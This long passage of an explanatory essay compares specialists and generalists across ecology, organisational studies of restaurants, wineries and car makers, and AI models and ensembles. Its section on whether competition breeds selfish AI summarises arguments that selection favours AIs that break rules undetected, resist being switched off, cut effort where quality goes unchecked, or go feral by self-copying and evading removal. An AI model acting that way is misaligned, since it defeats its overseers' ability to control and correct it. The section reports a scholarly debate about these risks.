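If 90% of tasks go to the right specialist and coordination lowers the group's score by 0.05, the group scores 0.87, above the generalist's 0.7. If coordination lowers the score by 0.25 instead, the group scores 0.67, slightly below the generalist.

| Tasks that reach the right specialist | No coordination cost | Cost of 0.05 | Cost of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
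| 90% | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| 70% | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| 50% (random) | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

When 90% of tasks reach the right specialist, the group beats the generalist at coordination costs of up to 0.22. If the coordination cost is above 0.30, the generalist wins even when every task reaches the right specialist. The group's lead also depends on how good the generalist is. A generalist that scored 0.9 would beat the group that scores 0.87.

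A group can do better still by keeping a generalist for doubtful cases. Suppose the orchestrator can identify the 10% of tasks it would otherwise send to the wrong specialist, and sends them to the generalist, which scores 0.7. After subtracting 0.05 for coordination, the group's score rises from 0.87 to 0.92. This works only if the orchestrator has low confidence in the assignments it would get wrong. Otherwise, those tasks still go to a specialist that scores 0.2.

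## Do broad or narrow firms survive longer?

Sociologists have used records of when businesses open and close, for restaurants and several other industries, to test whether Levins's theory applies to firms. Some restaurants serve breakfasts, pizza, steaks and curries, while others serve only noodles. Both kinds open and close often, and most are listed in telephone directories, so researchers can compare how long each kind lasts.

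In the 1970s, most theories of organisations focused on adaptation, in which managers notice a change and adjust the firm to it. Hannan and Freeman (1977), in *The population ecology of organizations*, argued that firms change too slowly for adaptation to explain much. If so, industries change mainly by selection, as some firms close and different kinds of firms open. Sociologists call this approach organisational ecology.

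Hannan and Freeman took from Levins the idea that specialists should do better in stable conditions and generalists in unstable ones. They also took from him an important exception. If conditions make very different demands on a firm, but each lasts only a short time compared with the firm's life, a specialist can wait for its own conditions to return, as a beach café can wait out two weeks of rain without adding an indoor menu.

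### Restaurants in 18 cities

Freeman and Hannan (1983), in *Niche width and the dynamics of organizational populations*, tested the theory on restaurants in 18 Californian cities, which they chose because demand varied differently across them. They judged breadth by the menu, counting a restaurant as a specialist if its menu was short and built around one type of food. They measured variability by how much demand changed from month to month, and grain by whether it changed in many small swings (fine-grained) or a few large ones (coarse-grained).

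*Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology* (Singh and Lumsden, 1990) sets out the predictions, which assume a strong trade-off. The table shows which restaurants are predicted to close less often.

| Pattern of demand | Low variability | High variability |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | Specialists | Specialists |
| Coarse-grained | Specialists | Generalists |

Older theories of organisation made the simpler prediction that generalists should do better whenever variability is high, because they spread their risk. The two approaches therefore disagree only about demand that varies a lot in small, quick swings, where Freeman and Hannan expected specialists to survive the brief bad spells.

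The death rates strongly supported the predictions for coarse-grained demand but only weakly supported those for fine-grained demand. The older theories make the same predictions for coarse-grained demand, so only the fine-grained case could have shown that Levins's theory adds something. Most of the restaurants also outlived the study, which makes differences in death rates harder to detect. Over three years, 14% closed and another 12% changed owner (Muller and Woods, 1991, *The Real Failure Rate of Restaurants*).

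Muller and Woods's own counts, from three other local markets, do support the idea that events outside a firm often determine whether it survives. More restaurants failed just after a recession or the closure of a large local employer.

Herriott objected in 1987 that the restaurant result didn't follow from Levins's theory. Under that theory, a mixture of specialists does better than an all-rounder when the trade-off is strong and the swings are large and lasting, as in the earlier bet-hedging example. Freeman and Hannan replied that a restaurant is too simple to contain such a mixture, although a multinational conglomerate might. A broad firm can therefore be one all-purpose operation or a collection of specialised divisions, and the restaurants are evidence only about the all-purpose kind.

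Bruggeman and Ó Nualláin (2000), in *A Niche Width Model of Optimal Specialization*, argued that sociologists had misapplied the biological model in three ways:

- They seemed to confuse traits with environments. What a restaurant can cook is a trait, while the demand it meets is part of its environment.
- They treated the best degree of specialisation as a property of a whole population, when the model predicts it for a single organisation.
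- They relied on a distinction between fine and coarse grain that the model doesn't need.

These criticisms leave the death rates unchanged but weaken the link to Levins. If grain is superfluous, for example, something else must explain why the predictions did better for coarse-grained demand. Bruggeman and Ó Nualláin also replaced the two categories, specialist and generalist, with a scale, so their version of the model predicts how specialised a firm should be.

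### How large firms make room for small ones

The restaurant predictions depend on how demand varies over time and don't account for what rivals do. In 1985 the sociologist Glenn Carroll proposed resource partitioning, a theory in which rivals are central. It applies to markets where large firms have lower costs and most customers want roughly the same thing.

Suppose beer drinkers' tastes run along a scale from 0 to 100, with most drinkers near 50. At first, five general brewers each cover 18 points without overlapping, so together they cover 90 points and leave 10 for specialists. The brewers nearest the centre have the most customers, so they grow, cut their costs and drive the others out. Two survive, one covering 15 to 60 and the other 40 to 85. Each is much broader than any of the original five, but they overlap in the centre and together cover only 70 points. This leaves specialists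 30 points, at the two ends of the scale.

The theory therefore predicts that as a few large firms take over a market, more specialists will open and fewer will close, while more generalists will close. Kovács infers that where breadth is a disadvantage and size is an advantage, a firm has to be either focused or large to survive. *Market partitioning and the geometry of the resource space* adds that specialists find more openings when customers' tastes differ in more ways. If tastes vary along a single scale, large firms can cover all of it, but when tastes vary in several ways, large firms leave gaps that specialists can fill, just as large balls packed into a box leave room for small ones.

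The American wine industry followed a similar pattern. Swaminathan (2001), in *Resource Partitioning and the Evolution of Specialist Organizations*, reports that the number of wineries fell from 989 in 1940 to 330 in 1967, then rose to 1,327 by 1990. Over the whole period, the four largest firms' share of capacity rose from 23% to 52.4%. Most of the new wineries were farm wineries, which make small amounts of wine from one or two kinds of grape. They survived even though, by one estimate, a winery that makes 5,000 cases a year spends about 2.4 times as much per case as one that makes three million. Swaminathan's analysis of when farm wineries opened and closed supported Carroll's theory.

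Most wineries were specialists, but they did not necessarily make most of the wine. In 1989, cheap "jug" wines from California, made mainly by the large wineries, still accounted for as much as 57% of the volume sold in the United States.

The number of American brewing firms rose from 43 in 1983 to more than 1,400 by mid-2000, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2002), and almost all the newcomers were microbreweries. Large brewers gained market share over the same decades. *Why the microbrewery movement?* (Carroll and Swaminathan, 2000) attributes the boom partly to the parts of the market that large brewers left unserved and partly to customers' preference for beer from small, traditional firms. Because of that preference, large brewers such as Anheuser-Busch had little success with the same kinds of beer, although they could make them. Farm wineries also did worse when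 they lost the features that customers expected of them, or when mass producers managed to pass as farm wineries too.

Specialists can survive without doing a narrow job better. Carroll, Dobrev and Swaminathan (2002), in *Organizational processes of resource partitioning*, list four reasons why small firms thrive alongside large ones. The specialist may serve a part of the market that large firms neglect, or tailor its product to each customer. The other two reasons are that some customers dislike mass production and some want to show off, and a product that is no better can satisfy both groups.

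It is also possible that concentration and the number of specialists rose together by coincidence. New tastes or laws can create niches, and several states passed laws to encourage farm wineries. In a 1998 paper on brewing, Swaminathan compared this explanation with Carroll's and found that the formation of new niches better explained the founding of small breweries.

The division between centre and edge may not last either. Swaminathan advised owners of successful microbreweries to be cautious about expanding, according to UC Davis's *Research Offers Caution for Craft Breweries*, but many expanded anyway. *Little Fish in a Big Pond* (Verhaal, Hoskins and Lundmark, 2015) followed 315 firms in 50 regional American markets over 11 years and found that specialist brewers were increasingly moving back into the generalists' territory. The number of specialists in a market helped predict this expansion,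 so crowding at the edge may have pushed some of them back towards the centre.

### Breadth and crowding among car makers

Microbreweries are both narrow and small, so it is hard to tell which trait matters for survival. Car makers often have one trait without the other. Ford sold more than 15 million Model Ts between 1908 and 1927, offering only one engine at a time, and for part of that period it had over half the world market. Volkswagen in the 1950s and Renault in the 1960s were also large firms with very narrow ranges.

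Dobrev, Kim and Hannan (2001), in *Dynamics of Niche Width and Resource Partitioning*, traced 828 French, 373 German and 995 British car makers from 1885 to 1981. They measured a firm's breadth as the difference in capacity between its largest and smallest engines, and crowding as the number of other firms whose engine ranges overlapped its own. After allowing for size, time in the industry and economic conditions, they estimated how breadth and crowding each affected the exit rate, the chance that a firm still making cars will soon stop.

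| | France | Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in exit rate for each extra 1,000 cc of breadth | −6% | −4% | −20% |
| Exit rate of a one-engine firm with 100 overlapping rivals, compared with one that has none | 1.65 times | 2.7 times | 2.7 times |
| Breadth needed to make up for 100 overlapping rivals | 8,333 cc | 25,000 cc | 4,500 cc |
| Average breadth | 1,870 cc | 1,850 cc | 1,140 cc |

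Broad firms survived longer than narrow ones facing the same number of rivals, although the difference in Germany was small enough to be chance and the one in France was borderline. But broad firms usually faced more rivals. Expanding even slightly beyond a single engine added many, and few firms were broad enough to make up for a hundred of them. In a crowded industry, most firms were therefore safest when they were narrow and away from the centre, and most at risk when they were narrow and in the centre.

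Among carmakers, crowding did no measurable harm until a firm had more than 50 overlapping rivals. Its effect faded as the industry aged, and in France it had disappeared after about 50 years. *Networks, Knowledge, and Niches* reports that crowding also reduced the life chances of semiconductor firms. The paper used patents to identify which firms were working on similar technology.

The advantage of breadth is less certain. When Dobrev and colleagues also controlled for a firm's market position, breadth no longer made a difference in France or Germany, though in Britain each extra 1,000 cc of breadth still lowered the exit rate by about 16%. In France, a firm whose range was centred 1,000 cc above the middle of the market had an exit rate about a third lower. A firm that added a luxury model became both broader and more upmarket, so some of the apparent benefit of breadth may have come from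 selling expensive cars.

The records are also thin. Half the British and German firms stopped making cars within about 1.8 years, and historians often don't know why, so the researchers counted unexplained exits as failures. They also had to estimate the output of most of the firms. They didn't measure grain, but judged from the industry's history that changes in technology and taste had been irregular and hard to predict, and so expected breadth to help. The results are therefore better evidence about breadth and crowding than about Levins's theory.

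The value of breadth can change as an industry matures, as it did among American car makers. *The Evolution of Organizational Niches* (Dobrev, Kim and Carroll, 2002) measured breadth as the range of horsepower across a firm's engines, and found that its effect on exit rates depended on the share of cars made by the four largest firms. When that share was 31%, the lowest on record, a firm that made more than 50 cars a year and whose engines spanned 20 horsepower had an exit rate about 40% lower than a similar firm with one engine. When the share was 99%, its exit rate was about 20% higher. The effect changed direction at a share of roughly 80%. Many observers credit General Motors' victory over Ford to its wide range of cars, but that victory came before a few firms had taken over the whole market.

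Carroll's theory predicts this pattern. Before large firms dominate the centre of the market, breadth helps a firm to reach it and grow. Once they dominate it, another broad firm has to compete with them on cost. The large firms could still do well, because the analysis measures the benefits of size separately from those of breadth.

### The risk of changing breadth

Even if the best breadth depends on the stage of the industry, Hannan and Freeman's argument about slow change suggests that it is dangerous for a firm to switch from broad to narrow, or the reverse. A firm that reorganises loses routines that worked, upsets the balance of power among its staff and has to rebuild relationships with suppliers and customers. It may fail before it reaches the breadth that would have suited it.

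Dobrev and colleagues studied firms in Europe and separated the effect of having a new range from the effect of changing to it. Broadening the range by 10% or more raised the exit rate of German firms by about 70%. Narrowing it by 10% or more raised the exit rate by 65% for French firms in their first three years. Neither change had a clear effect in Britain.

The danger seems to come mostly from moving to a different part of the market, rather than from breadth itself. Among firms in their first three years, those that shifted the midpoint of their range had an exit rate 2.6 times as high as those that didn't in Britain, and 1.9 times as high in France. Among older firms in both countries, the exit rate was about 40% higher for those that moved, and in Germany it was about 50% higher whatever the firm's age. Once the analysis accounted for these moves, broadening did not clearly raise the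 exit rate in any country, and in Britain it lowered the rate by about a quarter. But it is hard to broaden without moving, because a firm keeps the same midpoint only if it expands equally in both directions. A maker of small cars that adds a large one, for example, shifts its midpoint upwards.

Part of this risk may arise because firms that are already failing have more reason to try something new. Crowding prompted moves. A French firm with 75 overlapping rivals had about twice the odds of shifting its midpoint in a given year as a firm with none. The analysis controlled for crowding and size but not for profits, so some of the firms may have been in trouble before they moved. However, if firms were simply recovering from a disruption, the danger should have faded with time, and there was no sign that it did.

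American car makers in the 1920s faced both problems at once. Wayne Works, Martin Wasp and Napoleon Motors started successfully while the largest firms were increasing their control of the market. Encouraged by their early success, they added models aimed at the centre of the market, where they competed with much larger firms that had lower costs, and they did not survive.

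## How far does the ecological comparison hold for AI?

Critics of the restaurant research complained that sociologists had confused a firm's traits with its environment. The same mistake is easy to make with AI, where the environment is the work that people want done and a system's traits include the range of work it can do. When the two are kept separate, each main quantity in the theory has a rough counterpart in AI.

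| In ecology | In AI | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Variability | How fast the mix of tasks changes | Sort a company's requests by type and compare the mix from month to month |
| Grain | Whether one job mixes many tasks | Count the kinds of task in a typical job |
| Trade-off strength | How far a specialised model leads on its own tasks, and trails on others, at equal cost | Give general and specialised models the same tasks and the same budget |
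| Switching cost | Retraining, connecting new software, losing track of earlier work | Add up the time, money and output lost at each change |
| Fitness | How widely people use a system and build on it | Track its use, its revenue and the models derived from it |

The budgets have to be equal because general models are often much larger than specialised ones. A large general model that beats a small specialised one at everything may do so because of its size, and the small one may still be better value.

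Grain is harder to apply to AI because it depends on what counts as one individual. Thousands of copies of a model can run at once, each on a different job, so it makes most sense to treat one job as one lifetime. A tax return is then fine-grained if it involves reading receipts, looking up rules and writing to the client. A narrow system can't finish it alone, so either a general agent does it all or several specialists divide it. Calls to a helpline are coarse-grained if each caller has a single problem, and the company can send each call to a specialist in that problem.

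Switching tasks mainly burdens specialised models, which may need retraining where a general model needs only a new instruction. Suppose a specialised model loses a month's output to retraining and then scores 1.0. By the earlier formula for flexible types, it beats a general model that scores 0.7 only if the work stays the same for more than 3.3 months.

### Models change by design

Mutations arise whether or not they would help, whereas developers mostly change a model because they expect an improvement. The family trees of models are consistent with this. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Many were made by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, so their descent can be traced. In one tree, a model from IBM has 146 descendants. Eighteen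 of them descend from it directly, and only two of those have offspring of their own.

The researchers compared models by their listed licence, languages, task and other details. Models with the same parent were more like each other than like the parent. Random changes would usually produce the opposite, because each model would change in its own way. This suggests that developers tend to change a model in the same direction. The listed task differed from the parent's in 23% of cases, and 95% of those changes fitted a single ordering of tasks. Some of the resemblance may come from software that fills in the listed details automatically, and the researchers did not examine the models' parameters.

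A generalist species can be at a disadvantage even when breadth involves no trade-off, because it can lose abilities it seldom uses. AI developers can avoid much of this disadvantage by testing a new model on old tasks and going back to the previous version if it has got worse, which favours general models. But a developer who notices a neglected task can also aim a specialised model at it straight away, so a general model may not have an empty niche to itself for long.

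Design also speeds up adaptation. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) uses a mathematical model to compare three kinds of evolution and finds that natural selection alone can be extremely slow when the best type starts out rare. Passing on learned improvements is faster, and letting AI systems design their own variants is faster still, provided that they learn effectively. This speed does not in itself favour breadth, but it shortens the delays that worried Levins.

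### Copying, borrowing and reassigning

Easy copying favours breadth because a general model's training cost can be spread over more uses. Suppose a general model costs $100 million to train and does 10 billion tasks. Training then adds one cent to the cost of each task. If a hundred developers each spend $5 million training a specialised model from scratch, and their models do the same 10 billion tasks between them, training adds five cents. But if each developer instead fine-tunes the general model for $50,000, training adds 1.05 cents, including the cost of the general model. Easy copying therefore gives general models a large cost advantage over specialists trained from scratch, but hardly any over specialists fine-tuned from a general model.

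Copying also protects specialist AI systems from bad periods. A bad generation shrinks a biological lineage, so the A-specialist needed the condition it was suited to in more than 78% of generations to overtake the 0.7 generalist. A developer can store a specialised model when demand disappears and run a million copies when it returns. The model's scores across periods then combine more by addition than by multiplication, and the threshold falls towards 62.5%. The developer still has to stay in business in the meantime, which is easier with other products to sell.

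In AI, skills can also pass between lineages. *The Resource Frame* (Drexler, 2026) points out that birds' wings never passed to bats. When one AI team publishes a better design, however, others can adopt it at once. This erodes a specialist system's lead whenever developers of general models can find out how the system works. Small specialised models can likewise learn from a large general model's answers. Leads on both sides should therefore be shorter than in nature, except where companies keep their methods secret.

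Ensembles' biggest advantage is that they can change their membership from moment to moment. When all the work in Ito and Higginson's example was suddenly of one kind, half of the 100 specialists had nothing useful to do. An orchestrator could shut down the 50 idle specialists and start 50 more of the other kind, and the ensemble would then complete 100 units of work, compared with the generalists' 71. Drexler describes systems that already call up dozens of models on demand for short tasks. Replacing specialists in this way works only if a suitable specialist exists and the orchestrator recognises the task. A new copy also starts without what the others have learned on the job, so the orchestrator has to pass that on.

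### Levels of selection

Suppose a hospital buys a program that reads chest scans. The seller also offers programs for billing and staffing, and builds all three on the same foundation model. The purchase favours a specialised product, a general model and a broad company. Whether it is a win for specialists or generalists depends on whether one counts products or foundation models.

Hugging Face has a similar pattern. Laufer and colleagues found that models with many descendants tend to be listed with many languages, while their descendants are listed with one or a handful, most often English. The most downloaded model on the site was a narrow one that detects explicit images. The microbes in Sriswasdi's study may have followed a similar course, with generalists giving rise to many specialists. But the language lists may exaggerate the narrowing. A derived model's description is on average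 about half as long as its parent's, so some developers may not list every language their model still handles. The data are also a single snapshot, so they don't show whether narrow models stay in use for longer.

Selection can also act on parts of a system. Drexler argues that AI developers select parameters, designs and training methods, not whole systems that have to survive. A failed product's best ideas can therefore still spread to its rivals, whereas an animal that dies before reproducing passes on no genes.

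Choices at one level can work against those at another. A developer might train a model to be cautious, and a social media company might then pick the version that keeps people scrolling longest. The same can happen with breadth, when a developer builds a general-purpose model and a bank limits it to questions about mortgages.

### Does competition breed selfish AI?

People choose in all these cases, but they may have less freedom than it seems. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI meets the three conditions for selection (variation, retention and copying at different rates). He also argues that companies and armies have to adopt whatever works best and drop human checks that slow it down. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it, so it will tend to do better. A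 system that is hard to switch off is also more likely to stay in use. Hendrycks expects that, after many rounds of selection, the most influential AIs will be selfish, meaning that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. He accepts that the pressure depends on how fast AIs change, how much they vary and how hard their owners compete.

This argument is more about autonomy than about breadth or unity. Hendrycks expects many different AIs, and thinks a mixed group can outperform a uniform one, as an army with nurses and technicians outperforms one with only warriors. He also cites the finding that several AI systems together are more accurate than one, but those systems pool their answers to the same question rather than divide up a job.

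In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich agree that AI can meet the three conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet them too, and breeders have made many dogs meek by controlling which ones reproduce. AI developers similarly decide which models to release and which to drop, and they have reason to drop deceptive ones. Competition needn't prevent this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators insisted on safety. Boudry and Friederich add that a domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, since an army could select for lethality.

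Hendrycks anticipated the objection, arguing that the distinction between natural and artificial selection means little because a developer who has to keep up with rivals selects what competition demands. But the distinction matters for predicting traits. If customers punish deception, competition will select against it. Traits that customers can't see or don't think to check are harder to predict.

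In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of 20 agents that did arithmetic, all running on the same model with different system prompts. Agents earned money for each answer. When one went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, using an altered copy of a successful agent's prompt. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In another, agents paid for every token (a word or part of one) they wrote, and right and wrong answers earned the same. Accuracy there fell from 37% to 10%. Agents that wrote less also did less working out. When the team removed and copied agents at random, accuracy did not fall, so altering the prompts does not by itself explain the drop.

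A customer who checked the sums would have stopped paying for most of them, so the result applies mainly where quality is hard to judge. Breadth or autonomy could spread in the same way, without anyone choosing it, if it tends to come with something that buyers do pay for.

The argument has continued in 2026. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) says that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because developers can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* answers that dog breeders also relied on visible traits for millennia, without knowing any genetics. But breeders didn't select dogs for the ability to outthink them, which is roughly what Müller and colleagues fear with AI. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* responds that chess computers have far surpassed people without becoming harder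 to control. Chess computers are very narrow, though, and have little opportunity to do anything except play chess.

Boudry also argues that AI is less likely to converge on one type if it has many selectors with different tastes, just as many breeders produced many kinds of dog. The Hugging Face data only partly support this, because independent developers have made a great variety of models but have also pushed them in the same directions.

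All sides agree that AIs would be gravely dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves without human control. This would probably favour general agents more strongly than a market does. A feral system would have no owner to pay for its computing or send it suitable work, so each copy would have to find computers, get into them and avoid removal. An ensemble could spread only if its essential members travelled together, as a young leafcutter queen takes a piece of fungus from her old nest to start the new one. For now, humans mostly decide which systems get computing power, and *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that this will continue at least at first. But Müller and colleagues cite a case of AI systems copying themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Boudry thinks some AI will probably go feral eventually,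 and expects a long contest with defenders like the one over computer viruses.

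## Does breadth cost an AI model performance or money?

A hospital that wants AI to read chest scans can buy a model that does nothing else, or it can use a general one. If breadth has the same disadvantage in AI that it often has in yeast, the general model should read scans less well for the same money. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that this is what we should expect. One of the four authors is Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks. They give four main reasons:

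- Evolution and markets both reward organisms and firms that fit their surroundings closely.
- According to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, no single learning method is best for every problem.
- Training a model on several tasks can cause negative transfer, in which learning one task makes the model worse at another.
- AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, made its great advance by concentrating on one problem.

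All four are based on the point that a developer with a fixed budget can spend less on each task as the number of tasks grows. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore expect a model that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry to do worse at each task than a specialist.

Biology and AlphaFold are both weaker evidence than they seem that breadth reduces performance. The review by Forister and colleagues found few direct trade-offs in how well insects perform on different plants. AlphaFold beat earlier methods of predicting protein structure, but no general model was competing, so its success shows that focus works without showing that breadth would have hurt.

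Goldfeder and colleagues want a system that can learn any useful task quickly, not only a collection of fixed, narrow programs. They would judge the system by how fast it learns. It would be broad in what it could learn, even if it did one narrow job at a time.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered methods that search for a good solution by trying one after another. They proved that any two such methods do equally well on average over all possible problems:

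Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two methods, m is the number of different solutions tried, d is the list of scores those solutions get, and the sum runs over every possible problem f. When all problems count equally, both methods are equally likely to produce any given list of scores.

A similar theorem applies to learning from examples. Suppose a program has seen eight days of weather and has to predict rain or no rain for the next two. There are four possible outcomes. Whatever the program predicts, it gets both days right in one of them, one day right in two of them, and neither right in the last. If all four outcomes are equally likely, any program will average 50%, including one that specialises in rain, so the theorem doesn't in itself favour specialists. A specialist gains only if the problems it is used on fit its assumptions, and a broader method can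 gain in the same way if many problems have something in common.

The no-free-lunch theorem, under which all search methods perform equally well on average, almost certainly doesn't apply to real problems. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint (2003) explain that, for a set of equally likely problems, the theorem holds exactly when the set also contains every version of each problem with the scores shuffled among the solutions. If the problem is finding the highest point on a map, shuffling the heights would turn hills and valleys into random spikes, and nobody needs to search a landscape like that. Igel and Toussaint report that the kinds of problem people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy the condition.

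That alone doesn't make a general method a good choice. Wolpert (2020) says in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that the theorems never assumed real problems were equally likely, and that knowing they aren't is not enough to choose a method. The method still has to suit the problems that occur.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, offer evidence that neural networks suit a wide range of problems. The team measures the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that could produce it. A million alternating zeros and ones need only a short program, whereas a million random digits need one about as long as the digits themselves. Real data are mostly far simpler than random data, and neural networks tend to favour simple patterns. The team took networks designed for photographs and trained them on tables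 of figures, on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged as images. The networks still learned, and the team proved that much of their accuracy would carry over to new data. Even untrained language models, whose parameters are random, favoured simple sequences.

This evidence concerns methods of learning, and a developer could still use one method to train a separate model for every job. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) bears more directly on the choice between models. It proves that a model which predicts as well as possible over a mixture of tasks also matches every specialist on each task. A specialist that ignores a distinction does worse on other tasks where that distinction matters. But the proof covers a perfect generalist, and real models have limited capacity and training.

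### Hassabis's objection

In December 2025, LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence doesn't exist because human intelligence is highly specialised, and gave people's weakness at chess as an example. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, 2025). Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns, but argued that a general system could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and foundation models come close to this. He also found it remarkable that a brain evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all.

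Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people always have limited time, memory and attention, so they can solve only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and that people feel general because they can't see the problems they are unable to solve.

Both sides therefore agree that finite systems specialise, and much of the dispute is about what "general" means. Whether a model can solve every computable problem hardly matters for competition between AI systems, because buyers want help with a much smaller set of tasks, many of which use the same language, arithmetic and reasoning skills. Developers can measure how much one model gains or loses by covering the whole set.

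### Do abilities rise together?

Models that do well on one test generally do well on others. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* compares how different benchmarks (standard tests) rank the same models. The median correlation is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single underlying factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 language models on ten benchmarks.

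Some of this agreement comes from progress over time. Newer models have usually had more computing power and data, so they beat older ones at nearly everything. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. Allowing for release dates lowered the share to 77%, which is still high.

Krakauer also argues that models have begun to specialise. On four benchmarks, the general factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released after models trained to reason at length arrived that September. The drop may be due to chance, since the groups had only eight and four models. He adds that the correlations left after removing the general factor were mostly negative, averaging −0.24, but this is weak evidence of specialisation. The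 five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the general factor, so each model's remaining scores add up to nearly zero. Five sets of scores that do this will have an average correlation of about −0.25, whatever the models are like.

A positive correlation doesn't rule out a trade-off either. A huge training budget can raise a model's scores on every test and hide the trade-off, just as good general health can hide trade-offs in insects. Nearly all the leading models are generalists, so their scores don't show how good one would have been at mathematics if its developer had spent the whole budget on mathematics.

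Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* sets out two explanations for why scores on different benchmarks rise together. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on many tasks, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and they work on all of them because customers want them all. The article finds a hint of the contingent explanation in a smaller pattern that distinguishes Anthropic's Claude models, which were strong at tasks for agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. This fits what Anthropic had chosen to work on. If the contingent explanation is right, a general model can still be excellent at everything, but its developer has to pay for each improvement.

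### When learning one subject helps with another

There is a statistical reason to expect some benefit from breadth. By a result called Stein's paradox, someone who estimates three or more quantities can lower the total expected error by pooling the data, even if the quantities are unrelated, though an individual estimate may get worse. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) accept this reasoning in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, although they prefer specialised systems, partly for security. They point out that pooling may also take far more computing.

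In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small, 4-billion-parameter model. Each copy trained on 5,000 problems from one subject and was then tested on all four subjects. The table shows the gain in percentage points.

| Training subject | Maths test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
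| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Every number is positive, but the gains vary widely. Training on logic improved performance in mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, whereas only training on puzzles helped much with puzzles. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned a lot of mathematics in pre-training, so training on any kind of reasoning helped it use that knowledge.

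Negative transfer appeared when a model was trained on one subject after another. A model trained on science scored 38.3% on the science test, and further training on mathematics cut this to 25.4%. A model trained on mathematics first and then science scored 40.8% on the same test. Mixing the subjects mostly avoided the problem. A model trained on mathematics, science and logic together scored slightly lower than the specialist in mathematics (80.4% against 82.8%) but higher than the specialists in science (40.0% against 38.3%) and logic (95.4% against 88.1%). This generalist presumably had more training than any one specialist, but a company would have to train all three specialists to cover the same range.

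Other experiments also find more help than harm, with exceptions. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics improved a model's puzzle-solving but often made its coding worse. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports little sign of interference when a model trained on a mixture of six subjects. Some of the benefit may come from the teacher, a stronger model that the model learns from, rather than from the subject. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), models taught this way improved at mathematics even when all the practice questions were about code or science, and the choice of teacher mattered more than the subject of the questions.

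Languages show the disadvantage more clearly. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters. Part of the work compared models that divided their training equally between two languages with models that learned one. If the languages neither help nor hinder each other, a bilingual model needs twice as much training to reach the same level in either. Related languages such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped each other, so the bilingual model needed less than that. But the average pair interfered, even when both languages used the same script, and two separate models would then have taken less training than one bilingual model. (The team measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest.)

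Covering more languages also made training less efficient, most of all for English, which has plenty of text of its own and gains least from other languages. However, the harm from adding languages shrank as models grew. If that continues, breadth should harm the largest models least. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments used models much smaller than today's leading ones.

### Specialists on an equal budget

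A fair test of specialisation gives the general model and the specialists the same amount of computing. Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) ran such a test at Apple in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*. They sorted web pages into 16 groups by topic and trained one model on all of them. Partway through training, they made 16 copies of the model and trained each copy on a single group. A router then sent each question to the copy whose topic matched best.

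For models with 1.3 billion parameters, the best plan used 340 billion of the 720 billion training tokens on the shared phase, leaving about 24 billion for each specialist. Together, the specialists scored 1.5–2% higher on general-knowledge and reasoning tests than a single model of the same size trained on all 720 billion tokens. Specialists with 2.7 billion parameters beat a general model with 6.7 billion by 0.6%, though their combined training used the same amount of computing as the general model's. The smaller models would also be cheaper to run, because only one works on each question.

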